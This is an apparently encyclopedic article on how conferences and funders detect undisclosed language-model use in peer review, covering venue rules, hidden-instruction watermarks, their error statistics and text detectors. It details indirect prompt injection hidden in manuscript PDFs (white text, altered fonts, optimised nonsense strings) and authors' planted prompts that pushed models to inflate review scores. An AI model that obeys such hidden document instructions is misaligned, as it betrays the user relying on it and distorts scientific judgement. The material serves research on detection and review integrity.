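# Detecting and sanctioning undisclosed language model use in scientific peer review

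## What do venues forbid, and what counts as undisclosed use?

In peer review, researchers judge one another's work before a journal or conference publishes it or a funding agency pays for it. Reviewers are mostly unpaid, they read the manuscript in confidence, and the authors usually never learn who they were. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, reviewers have also been able to use language models, which are programs such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that write text in reply to a prompt. These programs can turn an uploaded manuscript into a fluent review within minutes.

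Some venues (conferences, journals and funders) forbid reviewers to use a language model at all. Others let reviewers use one to correct their English, or accept wider use if the reviewer declares it. Use is undisclosed when the reviewer does not declare it and the venue either forbids it or requires reviewers to declare it. In March 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) imposed the largest known penalty for undisclosed use, rejecting 497 papers because their authors included reviewers who had broken its rule on models.

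### A paper's path through a large conference

Researchers in most sciences publish their important results in journals and use conferences for talks. In computer science, including AI research, conferences review full papers and are normally the final place of publication, and researchers often rate the leading ones as high as journals or higher (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). A rejection from ICML is therefore roughly as serious for an author as a rejection from a leading journal is for a biologist.

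These conferences have grown fast. ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. In 2026, about 17,000 reviewers wrote 90,822 reviews for its main track, or about five each. They had four weeks, from 12 February to 12 March. Kim and colleagues link this workload to reviewers' growing use of language models.

Authors upload their papers anonymously at the end of January. The organisers first check for formal faults, such as too many pages or an author's name left in the text. They may reject a paper for these faults alone, and rejection by the organisers without a decision on scientific merit is called desk rejection. Meanwhile, reviewers "bid" on the papers they would like to read, and the organisers match papers to reviewers. Each reviewer then summarises the paper, sets out its strengths and weaknesses, and gives it an overall score from 1 to 6. The authors reply, and the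 reviewers may change their minds.

An area chair oversees the reviewers of a set of papers, leads their discussion and recommends a decision. ICML 2026 had 1,728 area chairs. They worked under 251 senior area chairs and four program chairs, who ran the whole process and announced the decisions on 30 April. The conference accepted 6,552 papers, or 26.6%.

Conferences no longer get enough reviewers from volunteers alone, so they require some authors to review. An author who must review other submissions in return for having a paper reviewed is a reciprocal reviewer. ICML 2026 required authors to name one qualified coauthor per submission for this duty, unless none was available. Nobody could be the reciprocal reviewer for more than two papers, and anyone with four or more submissions had to review. *Which Coauthor Should I Nominate in My 99 ICLR Submissions?* (Song, Yue and Zhang, 2025) describes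 a similar rule that the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) adopted for 2026. Authors nominated one coauthor per paper, and the conference would desk-reject the paper if that person reviewed irresponsibly. ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service of the computational linguistics conferences, found that some big laboratories nominated the same senior author for all their papers and so received far more reviewing than they gave. From May 2025, it could therefore call on any qualified author to review (ACL Rolling Review, *Changes to reviewer volunteering requirement and incentives in May 2025 cycle*, 2025).

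Reciprocal reviewing gives organisers leverage that journals mostly lack, because reviewers have their own papers at stake. Organisers now use desk rejection, once a remedy for bad formatting, to discipline reviewers. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, a negligent reviewer and their co-authors can lose every submission that carries the reviewer's name, "regardless of the merit of the submission". ICML lists breaking its rule on language models as an example of neglect. Each reviewer at ICML 2026 had to affirm on the review form that they had followed the rule and understood the possible consequences of a breach for their own submissions.

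### From help with reading to a delegated review

"Using a model" covers very different conduct. In the lightest uses, a reviewer asks a chatbot to explain an unfamiliar concept, look for prior work that the authors missed, or check a step in a proof. A reviewer may also write the review and have the model improve its grammar, clarity or tone. This produces an AI-polished review, which a person wrote and a model reworded without adding content. The model contributes more when the reviewer supplies a few bullet points and it expands them into paragraphs, often with reasons that the notes did not contain. A reviewer may also ask the model for the paper's weaknesses or for questions to put to the authors. In the heaviest use, the reviewer uploads the file, asks for a review and pastes in the answer. Kim and colleagues offered most of these uses as options in a survey of ICML reviewers, along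 with two from later in the process, drawing together the other reviewers' opinions and dealing with the authors' reply.

The finished text often doesn't show how much of the judgement a reviewer delegated to a model. A reviewer who asks a model for a list of weaknesses and writes them up by hand has delegated judgement, even though the prose is their own. If a reviewer instead forms every opinion alone and has a model reword each paragraph, the model has largely written the review without making any of the judgements. Reviewers can also breach confidentiality without delegating any judgement, for example by uploading the manuscript to ask what a lemma means.

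### The kinds of rule

A no-use rule forbids reviewers from using language models at all. The US National Institutes of Health, the largest public funder of medical research, adopted one early. In June 2023, NIH (2023) barred reviewers from using generative AI to analyse grant applications or formulate critiques of them, and required them to sign an agreement to comply. The only exception was for technology that a reviewer needs because of a disability and clears with the agency beforehand. The Australian Research Council followed on 7 July, after learning of reviews that ChatGPT had apparently written (STM Publishing News, *Science funding agencies say no to using AI for peer review*). ICML's 2025 rule barred reviewers from writing reviews with generative AI tools and from entering any content from a submission or review into them. Kim and colleagues found bans at several other conferences,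 including the computer vision meetings CVPR and ECCV in 2026.

A polishing-only rule lets a model improve the wording of a review but not supply its content. ACL Rolling Review comes close to this, though it also accepts tools that help check proofs. Reviewers must read the whole paper and write the content and argument themselves, and may not have a model produce the first draft. They may use one to paraphrase, which the guidelines justify mainly as help for non-native English speakers. These rules governed EMNLP 2025, a large conference on language processing that took its reviews from ACL Rolling Review. Under a penalty ACL Rolling Review set for that cycle, a reviewer who egregiously breached the guidelines on models could not bring their own papers to EMNLP or submit to the next round.

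ICLR 2026 instead allowed reviewers to use models, but required them to declare any use, even for grammar, and held them responsible for whatever the model wrote. A reviewer who had a model write the whole review was not automatically in breach, but was responsible for any falsehoods in it and any leak of the manuscript. In November 2025, after complaints about poor reviews, ICLR repeated that reviewers who posted false claims or invented references could lose their own submissions. The quantum information conference QIP has adopted a similar rule, and its *Policy for AI in Reviewing* includes a field on the review form where reviewers state how, and how much, they used a model.

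### ICML 2026's two policies

ICML's program chairs adopted two rules, one banning language models in review and one allowing them, because they concluded that no single rule would suit their community. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) describes the surveys they ran with the conference's integrity chair in November 2025, which went to people who had reviewed the year before. The first survey got 150 answers from 1,100 reviewers, and several respondents asked why a complete ban was not an option. The second included a ban and got 74 answers from 500 people. About 40% of those respondents strongly preferred the ban as reviewers, and about 30% strongly preferred being allowed to use a model. Small samples with response rates near 15% are weak evidence about a field this size, but they were enough to show that either rule alone would alienate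 many people.

Under ICML's conservative policy (Policy A), reviewers could not use language models at any stage. The only exception was inadvertent use through tools that now include them, such as web search or spelling checkers.

Under the permissive policy, or Policy B, reviewers could give the submission to a model, ask it about background concepts or unclear passages, search for related work with it, and have it polish the finished review. They could not ask it to:

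- summarise the paper,
- assess its quality or significance, or name its strengths and weaknesses,
- suggest key points, an outline or questions for the authors,
- write the review.

In ICML's example of good practice, the reviewer reads the paper with the model's help, closes the model, writes the summary, judgement and questions alone, and reopens the model only for help with the wording. The model also had to be "privacy-compliant", meaning that its provider did not train on the user's data and kept the data only for a limited time. The chairs conceded that this definition was oversimplified and that they could not realistically enforce it.

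Authors first chose whether to require the conservative policy for their paper or allow the permissive one, and they required the conservative policy for 7,041 of 23,918 main-track papers (29.4%). Of the 16,824 reviewers ICML asked, 16.2% preferred the conservative policy, 33.9% preferred the permissive one, and 49.9% accepted either. Each reviewer then received one policy for all their papers, with a reminder on every assignment. Papers under the conservative policy went only to reviewers under that policy, while papers that allowed the permissive policy could get reviewers under either. Within these limits, the chairs also assigned some papers and reviewers at random to test whether the policy changes the reviews.

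How freely reviewers accepted the ban matters when judging those who broke it. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, stress that nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy ended up under the conservative one, because everyone there had chosen it or had agreed to either. This is broadly right, but reviewers whose own papers required the conservative policy had to be willing to review under it, so some had to agree in order to keep models away from their work. Kim and colleagues also count a further 486 reviewers whom area chairs recruited while reviewing was under way and ICML simply placed under the conservative policy. Reviewers still knew about the ban, yet 22.5% of the conservative-policy reviewers who answered an anonymous survey afterwards said they had used a model.

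### The rules in late 2026

Venues have kept changing their rules, and the newest rules tend to require records of what the reviewer did. In 2025 NeurIPS, the other very large machine learning conference, told reviewers not to share submissions with "anyone or any LLMs", though they could still ask a model about general concepts. In 2026 it forbade reviewers to use any model except one that it supplied, which they could use only on papers where it was specifically allowed. This exception was for an experiment in which NeurIPS planned to randomly assign consenting reviewers, for each paper, to work unassisted, with open-ended help from the model, or with structured help. It planned to log everything the reviewers typed and all of the model's responses.

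ICLR's rule for 2027 still requires reviewers to disclose model use, but makes doing so laborious. Under ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*, a reviewer who generates or edits any part of a review with a model must also file the original assessment in their own words, along with their exchange with the model. The chairs may see this material, but the authors never do. If the original differs substantially from the final review, or if a model wrote the "original" too, ICLR treats that as misrepresentation and may reject all the reviewer's papers. The organisers suggest submitting the unpolished text instead of using a model.

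Publishers mostly allow reviewers to use language models only for help with language. Kim and colleagues put *Nature*, *PNAS* and the conferences of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) in this group, with different limits on what may go into the model. *Nature* allows reviewers to enter manuscript text as long as the tool is not public or unsecured. Kim and colleagues describe ACM as prohibiting this altogether, but the ACM policy passage quoted in ACM RESPECT's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools* bars only third-party systems that do not promise confidentiality. Individual ACM-linked meetings can be stricter. The *Guidelines for Use of Generative AI Tools* of ISCA, a computer architecture conference, forbid any assistance. Among funders, NSF's *Notice to Research Community* forbids reviewers at the US National Science Foundation from uploading proposals to "non-approved"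 tools, which leaves room for approved ones, while the NIH notice makes no such exception.

### Why venues restrict models

Confidentiality is the oldest reason for restricting language model use in peer review, and the one funders rely on. NIH argued that a reviewer must give a model a lot of detail to get a critique of a specific application, and that nobody can guarantee where those details go or who will later use them. ISCA's organisers expect reviewers to destroy their copies of a paper afterwards, which a reviewer cannot do with a copy on a company's server. Because a review discusses unpublished work, ACL Rolling Review forbids reviewers to paste even their own report into a tool that does not protect privacy. But confidentiality alone cannot justify a total ban, because a model running on the reviewer's own computer does not send the material to anyone else.

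Authors may object to having a model read or judge their work, however securely it runs. ICML's two policies let authors decide whether to accept this. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues write that the permissive policy is available only where authors consent to that form of review.

Another reason for restricting model use is that reviewers are responsible for the judgement. Authors submit to a conference to have competent people assess their work, and the ICML chairs' top priority was that reviewers not hand that assessment to a model. This reason best explains why the permissive policy allowed reviewers to use a model for explanation and polishing, but not for strengths, weaknesses and questions.

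Such fine distinctions make the rules harder to enforce. Agarwal and colleagues recognised before the conference that if reviewers may polish their writing with a model, the organisers cannot treat model-written prose as proof of a breach. About 70% of their respondents said they were likely to use a model for polishing, and about 40% said that losing help with writing would hamper them or might make them give up reviewing. The chairs allowed polishing despite the enforcement problem. A ban on all use is cruder, but it at least lets a venue say what a violation looks like.

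### Measuring a test's mistakes

Any test for undisclosed use will miss some breaches and may wrongly flag some reviews that followed the rule. The detection rate is the share of model-written reviews that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of rule-abiding reviews that it flags. Suppose a venue bans models and receives 1,000 reviews, 100 written by a model and 900 by people who obeyed the ban. If a test flags 80 of the 100 and 9 of the 900, its detection rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 1%. Of the 89 flagged reviews, 9, or about one in ten, came from reviewers who did nothing wrong.

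The family-wise error rate is the probability that a test wrongly flags at least one review in the whole set examined. If a test with a 1% false positive rate errs independently on each of the 900 honest reviews, its family-wise error rate is $1 - 0.99^{900}$, or about 99.99%, so a venue that uses it to punish people is practically certain to accuse somebody falsely. Lowering the family-wise error rate to one in 10,000 would require a false positive rate of about one in nine million. Agarwal and colleagues give a family-wise error rate of 0.0001 for the test behind ICML's rejections. Across the roughly 53,000 reviews under the conservative policy, that implies an average false positive rate of about one in 530 million.

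All these figures depend on the venue's rule, which determines which reviews count as honest. Suppose a reviewer writes a careful assessment, has ChatGPT smooth the English and tells nobody. A test that flags this review correctly detects a breach under ICML 2025's rule, but the same flag is a false positive under ICML 2026's permissive policy. At ICLR 2026, using ChatGPT this way is a breach only because the reviewer did not declare it.

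## How can instructions hidden in a manuscript reveal a model-written review?

Conference organisers control the manuscript file that a reviewer downloads, although they cannot watch the reviewer work or see any chatbot records. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews*, use this control to test for model-written reviews. The organisers draw a phrase at random, hide an instruction in the file telling any model to use it in the review, and then search the submitted review for the phrase. A model that reads the file will often include the phrase, whereas a reviewer working without a model never sees the instruction and has no special reason to write those words.

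The hidden text is called a hidden-instruction watermark. ICML 2026 used a version of this method to identify the reviewers whose papers it then rejected. Nihar Shah, one of the four researchers who developed the method, was the conference's scientific integrity chair.

The method works because chatbots can read text in a PDF that people cannot see. Ma, Su and colleagues (2026) explain in *IntraGuard* that the format separates a document's underlying structure from its appearance on the page. Chatbots commonly extract the stored text, including white letters on a white background, and then join the manuscript and the reviewer's request into a single input. Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) point out in *ChatGPT*, a paper on hidden text in manuscripts, that the model cannot distinguish the document's text from the user's. It may therefore follow an instruction in the manuscript as if the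 reviewer had typed it.

Security researchers call such hidden instructions indirect prompt injection and mostly study them as attacks. Some authors have used them to solicit praise from models. In a 2025 statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, ICML called that misconduct but accepted hidden text meant to detect reviewers' use of models.

### Choosing the phrase and hiding the instruction

A good phrase is one that models reliably include in the review and reviewers don't notice. It should also survive rewording, and the organisers must be able to calculate how often it would appear by chance. Rao and colleagues tried three kinds of phrase, which meet these requirements to different degrees.

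One hidden instruction tells the model to begin its review with a particular phrase. The organisers build the phrase by filling five slots from short lists. The first slot is "This" or "The", and the second is one of five nouns, such as "paper" or "study". The lists allow $2 \times 5 \times 5 \times 4 \times 6 = 1{,}200$ openings, including "This paper explores the key aspect". All of them sound natural, so a reviewer who pastes in a model's answer is unlikely to notice anything odd.

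Another was a technical term, one of the 1,000 rarest among the 9,482 different keywords of papers submitted to ICLR 2024. The hidden instruction was to put the term in quotation marks somewhere in the review, because models tend to keep quoted words unchanged when they paraphrase.

They also tried an invented citation. They paired one of 9,999 common American surnames with a year from 2014 to 2024 and had the model open with, for example, "Following Baker et al. (2019), this paper". This gives $9{,}999 \times 11 = 109{,}989$ possible citations, and the large number matters a great deal for the statistics. But a reviewer who proofreads carefully may notice that the cited work doesn't exist and delete the reference.

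The researchers mostly hid the instruction as white text at the end of the PDF. They also tested a manipulated font that displays the stored letters as different characters. In their example, a reader sees a harmless line saying the paper was submitted to ICLR, while the stored text is the instruction. Some chatbots read the page as an image, which defeats both techniques, so the researchers also tried very small but visible text in French.

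### Why an honest reviewer is unlikely to match

The protection against false accusations comes from the random draw. Let $W$ be the set of candidate phrases and $|W|$ the number of them. For each review, the organisers draw one phrase, $w^*$, with every candidate equally likely. An honest reviewer then writes a review that happens to contain some set $V$ of the candidates, usually none. Since the draw has nothing to do with what the reviewer writes, the probability that the drawn phrase is among those in the review is

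$$P(w^* \in V) = \frac{|V|}{|W|}.$$

The test flags a review only if it contains $w^*$ and no more than $k$ candidates in total. An honest review can therefore trigger the test only if $|V| \leq k$, so the false positive rate is at most $k/|W|$. Without the limit $k$, the test would always flag a review that contained every candidate, whoever wrote it. If the phrase must appear in a fixed place, such as the beginning, only one candidate can fit there, so $k = 1$. For the invented citation, this gives a false positive rate of at most 1 in 109,989.

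This argument does not depend on how people write, so with a random phrase the bound holds for each reviewer separately, including one who writes exactly like ChatGPT. Rao and colleagues contrast it with tests that look for words or habits typical of models. Such a test might have a low average error rate and still flag the same person every time, because that person's natural style resembles a model's. Styles also change as people read more model-written text, so old reviews don't reliably show how people write new ones.

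Reviews from before ChatGPT support the formula. The researchers searched 10,022 reviews from ICLR 2021 for the 1,000 technical terms and found an average of 4.6 in each. Although the terms were rare as keywords, 99.8% of the reviews contained at least one. From the average, the formula predicts that a randomly drawn term will appear by chance in about 0.46% of reviews. With $k$ set at 50, the test wrongly flagged 0.48%.

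The proof holds only if the reviewer doesn't know the phrase. If a reviewer has read the hidden text, their review may depend on it, and the bound no longer applies to them.

### Testing thousands of reviews at once

A false positive rate of 1 in 109,989 looks negligible, but a large conference runs the test many thousands of times. The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error that the organisers will tolerate overall by the number of tests. Suppose they want a family-wise error rate of at most $\alpha = 1\%$ across $|R| = 10{,}000$ reviews. Each review may then have a false positive rate of at most one in a million, which means a limit of

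$$k = \frac{\alpha |W|}{|R|} = \frac{0.01 \times 109{,}989}{10{,}000} \approx 0.11.$$

But a review that contains the drawn phrase contains at least one candidate, so a test with a limit of 0.11 can never flag a review, even one written entirely by a model. A refinement called the Holm–Bonferroni method fails for the same reason. It needs at least one review whose match has a probability below one in a million of occurring by chance, and the strongest possible match here has a probability of about nine in a million.

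Bonferroni is wasteful because it gives every review the same share of the error budget. Most honest reviews contain no candidate phrase at all, so they cannot produce a false match and need no share. Rao and colleagues instead treat the budget as common to all the reviews. If $V_i$ is the set of candidates in review $i$, the probability of at least one false flag is no greater than the sum of the individual probabilities:

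$$P(\text{any false flag}) \leq \sum_i \frac{|V_i|}{|W|} = \frac{N}{|W|},$$

where $N$ is the number of times that any candidate turns up in any review. As long as $N$ is at most $\alpha |W|$, the organisers can flag every review that contains its own phrase and still keep the family-wise error rate below $\alpha$. For the invented citation and a 1% budget, they can afford 1,099 occurrences. The ICLR 2021 reviews contained 0.032 candidate citations each on average, or about 320 in total. The budget easily covers this, so the organisers can test every review.

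If $N$ is too large, the organisers exclude reviews or phrases from the test until the total fits. Excluding a review loses only that review, while excluding a phrase loses every review whose paper drew it. With 10,000 reviews and 109,989 possible citations, that is an average of 0.09 reviews per phrase, but with only 1,200 possible openings it is about eight. At each step, the researchers' algorithm picks the option that loses fewer reviews. The organisers must finish the exclusions before they look up which phrase belongs to which paper, since otherwise their choices could depend on the draw and the proof would fail.

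The size of the candidate set therefore determines whether the test is useful for a whole conference. To show this, Rao and colleagues added 100 model-written reviews, each containing its assigned phrase, to the ICLR 2021 reviews and ran the test at a family-wise error rate of 1%.

| | Invented citation | Opening words | Technical term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate phrases | 109,989 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
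| Occurrences the 1% budget allows | 1,099 | 12 | 10 |
| Approximate occurrences in the ICLR 2021 reviews | 320 | 120 | 45,700 |
| Detection rate among the 100 added reviews | 100% | 6% | 0% |

None of these tests flagged an honest review. When the researchers lowered the limit on false positives for invented citations to 0.1%, they had to exclude 22 of the citations, and the detection rate fell to 92%. The detection rates for citations were the same on 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024, again with no false positives.

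The detection rate of 100% applies to reviews that already contained the phrase, so it measures only whether the statistics let the organisers act on a match. The share of model-written reviews that a venue catches also depends on how often models insert the phrase and how often reviewers leave it in. The absence of false positives among 10,022 reviews is, by itself, compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. The proof, which relies on the random draw, is stronger evidence that the rate is much lower.

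ICML 2026 made chance matches even rarer by drawing two phrases for each paper. Agarwal and colleagues describe a dictionary of 170,000 phrases, which yields about 14.4 billion possible pairs. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the conservative policy contained eight dictionary phrases by chance. A test with one phrase would then produce about 2.5 false matches. Eight phrases form only 28 pairs, so a test that requires both phrases would be expected to produce about 0.0001 false matches, about the same as the family-wise error rate that ICML published. A venue that wants to use ordinary-sounding phrases needs a safeguard like this. NeurIPS hid similar instructions in its papers in 2026, and according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the phrases included "The claims of the paper",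 which many people might write unprompted.

### How often models inserted the phrase

For the main experiment, Rao and colleagues hid instructions in papers submitted to ICLR 2024 and asked four models to review them: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave each model 100 papers through its API. Because most reviewers would upload a file to a website instead, they also tested 30 papers by hand in the ChatGPT web application and got similar results.

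When the instructions were hidden in white text, the invented citation appeared in 95% to 100% of the reviews, depending on the model, and in 98.6% on average. The opening words appeared in 80% to 96%. The technical term appeared about as often with most models, but in only 45% of the reviews by o1-mini.

The detailed results show that the 98.6% figure applies only to white text, although the paper's introduction presents it as an average across models and hiding techniques. A simple average across all the models and all three techniques is about 88%. Small French text also worked well for citations (92% to 97%) but hardly ever for technical terms, probably because the term was lost in translation. The manipulated font gave less consistent results. In a pilot with 30 papers, the citation appeared in every review by o1-mini, 57% of those by Claude and 3% of those by Gemini.

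The instruction's position in the file also mattered. In a further test with GPT-4o and 50 papers, Rao and colleagues moved the instruction from the end of the file to a page in the middle. The share of reviews containing the citation fell from 87% to 46% with the manipulated font, and the share containing the opening words fell from 80% to 21% with white text. Such large drops from a small change suggest that a venue should test its exact set-up on current models before relying on any published success rate.

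The researchers also tested what remains after a second model paraphrases the review. The invented citation survived in 94% of cases with Gemini, 98% with Claude and 100% with ChatGPT. The quoted technical term survived in 81% to 95%. The opening words never survived, since rewording changes this kind of phrase. Together with the statistics, these results make the invented citation by far the best of the three, although an attentive reviewer may notice it.

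Funding agencies could use the same method. When GPT-4o reviewed 52 grant proposals to the US National Science Foundation that applicants had made public, it included the citation in 89% of its reviews, the technical term in 81% and the opening words in 77%. These rates are lower than the 98% the same model reached on conference papers. The difference may be due to the type of document, but with 52 proposals the margin of error is about ten percentage points.

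Finally, the researchers replaced the readable instruction with a string of apparent nonsense. An algorithm adjusts the string step by step until it makes a particular model produce the phrase. After 6,000 steps, these strings worked in 85% to 100% of the reviews by two older open models, Llama 2 and Vicuna 1.5. But the algorithm needs access to a model's internal workings, which the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude do not give, and the researchers leave open whether the method would work on those models.

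### Do newer models still follow hidden instructions?

All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. Companies have good reasons to train their models to ignore instructions in strangers' documents, because an assistant that follows commands hidden in an email or a web page endangers its user. If they succeed, they will also disable the watermark.

ICML's organisers ran their own tests shortly before the submission deadline in January 2026. Agarwal and colleagues report that most of the leading models followed the instructions more than 80% of the time, and that the result may have depended on how a model read the PDF. They don't name the models or give the number of papers. The figure is also hard to compare with the earlier 98.6%, because ICML asked for two phrases from a different dictionary. Still, the tests show that the method worked on most of the models that ICML's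 reviewers were likely to use a few weeks later.

Ma and colleagues ran the largest later test, with 17,844 cases across seven settings of commercial chatbots and manuscripts in the formats of 12 venues from various disciplines. They worked the instruction into the text already on the page instead of adding a separate block of hidden text. In the best case, 84% of the reviews contained the planted words. Instructions for the chatbot to refuse the request or warn the reviewer succeeded in up to 76% of cases. A venue that wants to deter reviewers more than catch them might prefer such an instruction, since the reviewer learns of the problem before submitting anything.

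*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* by Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gives more reason for doubt. They hid an instruction to give only a positive review in 898 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR and had 12 models review each paper with and without it. The instruction raised the scores of 76% of the papers that Gemini 3 Flash had scored below 8 out of 10 without it. The equivalent share was only 9.5% for GPT-5.4 and between 9% and 13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, depending on the conference. It was 68% for the older GPT-4o-mini, so OpenAI's models at least seem to have become much more resistant.

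This evidence about watermarks is indirect, because a model that rejects a plainly hostile instruction to falsify a judgement might still follow one to include a harmless phrase. Results from ICML and from Ma and colleagues suggest that many do. But if the difference between model families carries over even in part to watermarks, a reviewer's chance of getting caught will depend on which company's chatbot they use, which has nothing to do with how badly they behaved. Li and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both published in May 2026, so neither study covers models released since then.

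In *SemTrace*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to make the signal itself less conspicuous by replacing the odd phrase with a choice of facts. Their software extracts 24 true statements from a paper, preferring ones that reviews seldom mention, and arranges them in 12 pairs. A hidden instruction tells the model to mention a particular statement from each pair, and a second program checks which statements the review supports. The signal adds nothing false to the review, and a reviewer who proofreads it sees only accurate details from the paper.

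In tests on papers from ICML 2023 and ICLR 2024, Zhang and colleagues could set a threshold that caught 100% and 98% of the marked reviews without flagging any unmarked ones. After another model paraphrased the reviews, detection fell to 68% and 92%. They tested only one open model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which wrote to a fixed layout. The unmarked reviews came from the same model, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the method would flag a person who read the paper closely and happened to pick the same details. SemTrace so far has no proof that covers this risk, unlike Rao and colleagues' method.

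### What a match proves

When a review contains its assigned phrase and chance is not a plausible explanation, the phrase must have come from the hidden text. Normally this means that a model read the manuscript file and some of its output ended up in the review, but the model may not have formed the opinions. The test cannot distinguish reviews that models "generated", to use the word in the title of Rao and colleagues' paper, from reviews in which a model played a smaller part.

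A reviewer might upload a paper to ask a model what a lemma means, write the whole review unaided, then paste the draft into the same conversation and ask for better English. The manuscript and its hidden instruction are still in the conversation, so the model may well add the phrase to the polished text. The organisers would then find the same match as in a review written entirely by a model, even though the reviewer had made every judgement. Polishing their own text (73.8%) and understanding the paper (66.5%) were the uses of models that reviewers reported most often in the survey by Kim and colleagues.

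A reviewer who rewrites a model's list of weaknesses in their own words will probably leave out the planted phrase. The watermark depends on the reviewer copying the model's wording, so it can miss ideas that were taken from the model and reworded.

A match is still enough to show a breach where reviewers may not use models, or where they may not upload manuscripts, as at NeurIPS 2026, since a model cannot follow an instruction in a file it has never received. Under ICML's permissive policy, which allowed both uploading and polishing, a match is not evidence of wrongdoing, and ICML acted only on reviews written under its conservative policy. Agarwal and colleagues claimed only that a flag meant the reviewer had used a model at some point in composing the review. They did not judge the review's quality or the reviewer's intentions.

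The test works only if the model receives the manuscript with the hidden instruction, so a reviewer who runs only their own draft through a language tool cannot trigger it. This spares people who inadvertently use a spelling checker that contains a language model, which ICML allowed even under the conservative policy. But the test also misses reviewers who break a no-use rule by pasting only their own text into a chatbot.

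### How an honest review can contain the phrase

When a review contains the hidden phrase but no model wrote it, the most likely explanation is that the reviewer found the instruction and wrote about it. A conscientious reviewer who finds hidden text asking for certain words may reasonably suspect that the authors are cheating, and may quote the text in the review as evidence. Drawing the phrase at random does not prevent this kind of false match, because the reviewer has seen the phrase the organisers drew.

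Reviewers sometimes find the hidden text. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover who reviewed eight papers for NeurIPS 2026, told The Transmitter that he sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, which makes some of the hidden instructions visible. He assumed the authors had written the first one he found and initially rejected the paper because of it. He changed his mind only after finding hidden text in a second paper and seeing other researchers discuss it on Reddit. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, spotted the same prompt in all four papers she was reviewing and in the organisers' copy of her own submission. People who use software to read documents aloud could presumably also come across hidden text without looking for it.

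For this reason, a person has to read every flagged review before the organisers act on it. At ICML, someone inspected each case to make sure that the reviewer wasn't just pointing out the watermark. This is usually easy to check. A reviewer who opens with "Following Baker et al. (2019), this paper" and moves on has used the phrase, while one who warns the area chair about a suspicious reference to Baker has reported it. But the inspector can't tell how much of the review came from the model, since the text looks the same whether that was a little or a lot.

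Auer's first reaction also suggests that hidden instructions can harm authors. A reviewer cannot tell from the file whether the authors or the organisers planted an instruction, and may punish the authors for something the organisers did. Auer thinks other reviewers may have rejected papers for this reason. The NeurIPS committee said it was answering every reviewer who reported hidden text and asking them not to penalise the paper, but this helps only if the reviewer gets in touch. Organisers could prevent the misunderstanding by announcing the watermark beforehand, but this would also warn the people they hope to catch. The NeurIPS committee declined to discuss its instructions in detail for fear of making them less effective.

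Hidden instructions are hard to keep secret. Agarwal and colleagues write that ICML's watermark was public knowledge for almost the entire review period and that it is not difficult to get around. A reviewer may remove the hidden text or edit the phrase out of the review, and sometimes the model does not follow the instruction. They expected to catch only some of the most careless cases, in which a reviewer uploads the PDF and pastes the answer straight into the form. Organisers therefore cannot tell from the watermark whether a review without the phrase came from an honest reviewer, a model that did not follow the instruction, or a reviewer who used a model a little more carefully.

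## How do text detectors decide that a model wrote a review?

A text detector is software that scores a text, from its prose alone, for signs that a model wrote it. The user picks the threshold at which a review counts as model-written. Some detectors measure how predictable the words are. Others measure how closely the text resembles known model writing, either in general or about the same paper. Detectors don't require a change to the manuscript, as hidden-instruction watermarks do, so a venue can run them on any review, including old ones and ones from which the reviewer has deleted a planted phrase.

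### Predictable words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and usually picks one of the likelier ones, whereas people more often choose words that a model would rate as unlikely. The simplest detector runs the finished review through a language model and averages the logarithms of the probabilities that this model assigns to the tokens on the page. For a review with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$, this log-likelihood score is

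$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

The closer the score is to zero, the more predictable the text.

Suppose a review starts with "The paper is well written", and the model assigns the last four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.8. The score, which is the average natural log of these probabilities, is −0.86. If another review starts with "The paper is oddly silent", the last two words might get probabilities of 0.01 and 0.05, which lowers the score to −2.30. A detector with a threshold of −1.5 flags the first opening but not the second. But people wrote "The paper is well written" long before ChatGPT, so a score based on so few words is unreliable. Even in a longer text, stock phrases raise the score of a review that a person wrote, which makes a false flag more likely.

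The usual way to set the threshold is to score reviews that people certainly wrote. To aim for a false positive rate of 1%, an organiser could take 1,000 reviews from before ChatGPT and set the threshold so that it flags ten of them. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, chose thresholds that flagged none of the human reviews in their calibration set, which came from NeurIPS 2013 to 2015. The organiser also needs a model to supply the probabilities. Because the organiser doesn't know which chatbot a reviewer used and lacks full access to the popular ones, they have to use a smaller open model instead. Saha and colleagues used Llama 3 8B.

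Log-likelihood depends partly on a review's subject, not only on who wrote it. A model-written review of an obscure paper may look human because it contains rare terms, and a person's bland summary of a familiar idea may look model-written. Two newer detectors correct for this by comparing the text's predictability with the level expected for that passage.

Fast-DetectGPT compares the words in the review with other words that a model might have put in the same places. It computes the log-likelihood of the actual text, $\ell$, along with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the log-likelihoods that the alternatives would get. The score is

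$$d = \frac{\ell - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

A model's own writing tends to score well above its alternatives, and human writing lies closer to their average.

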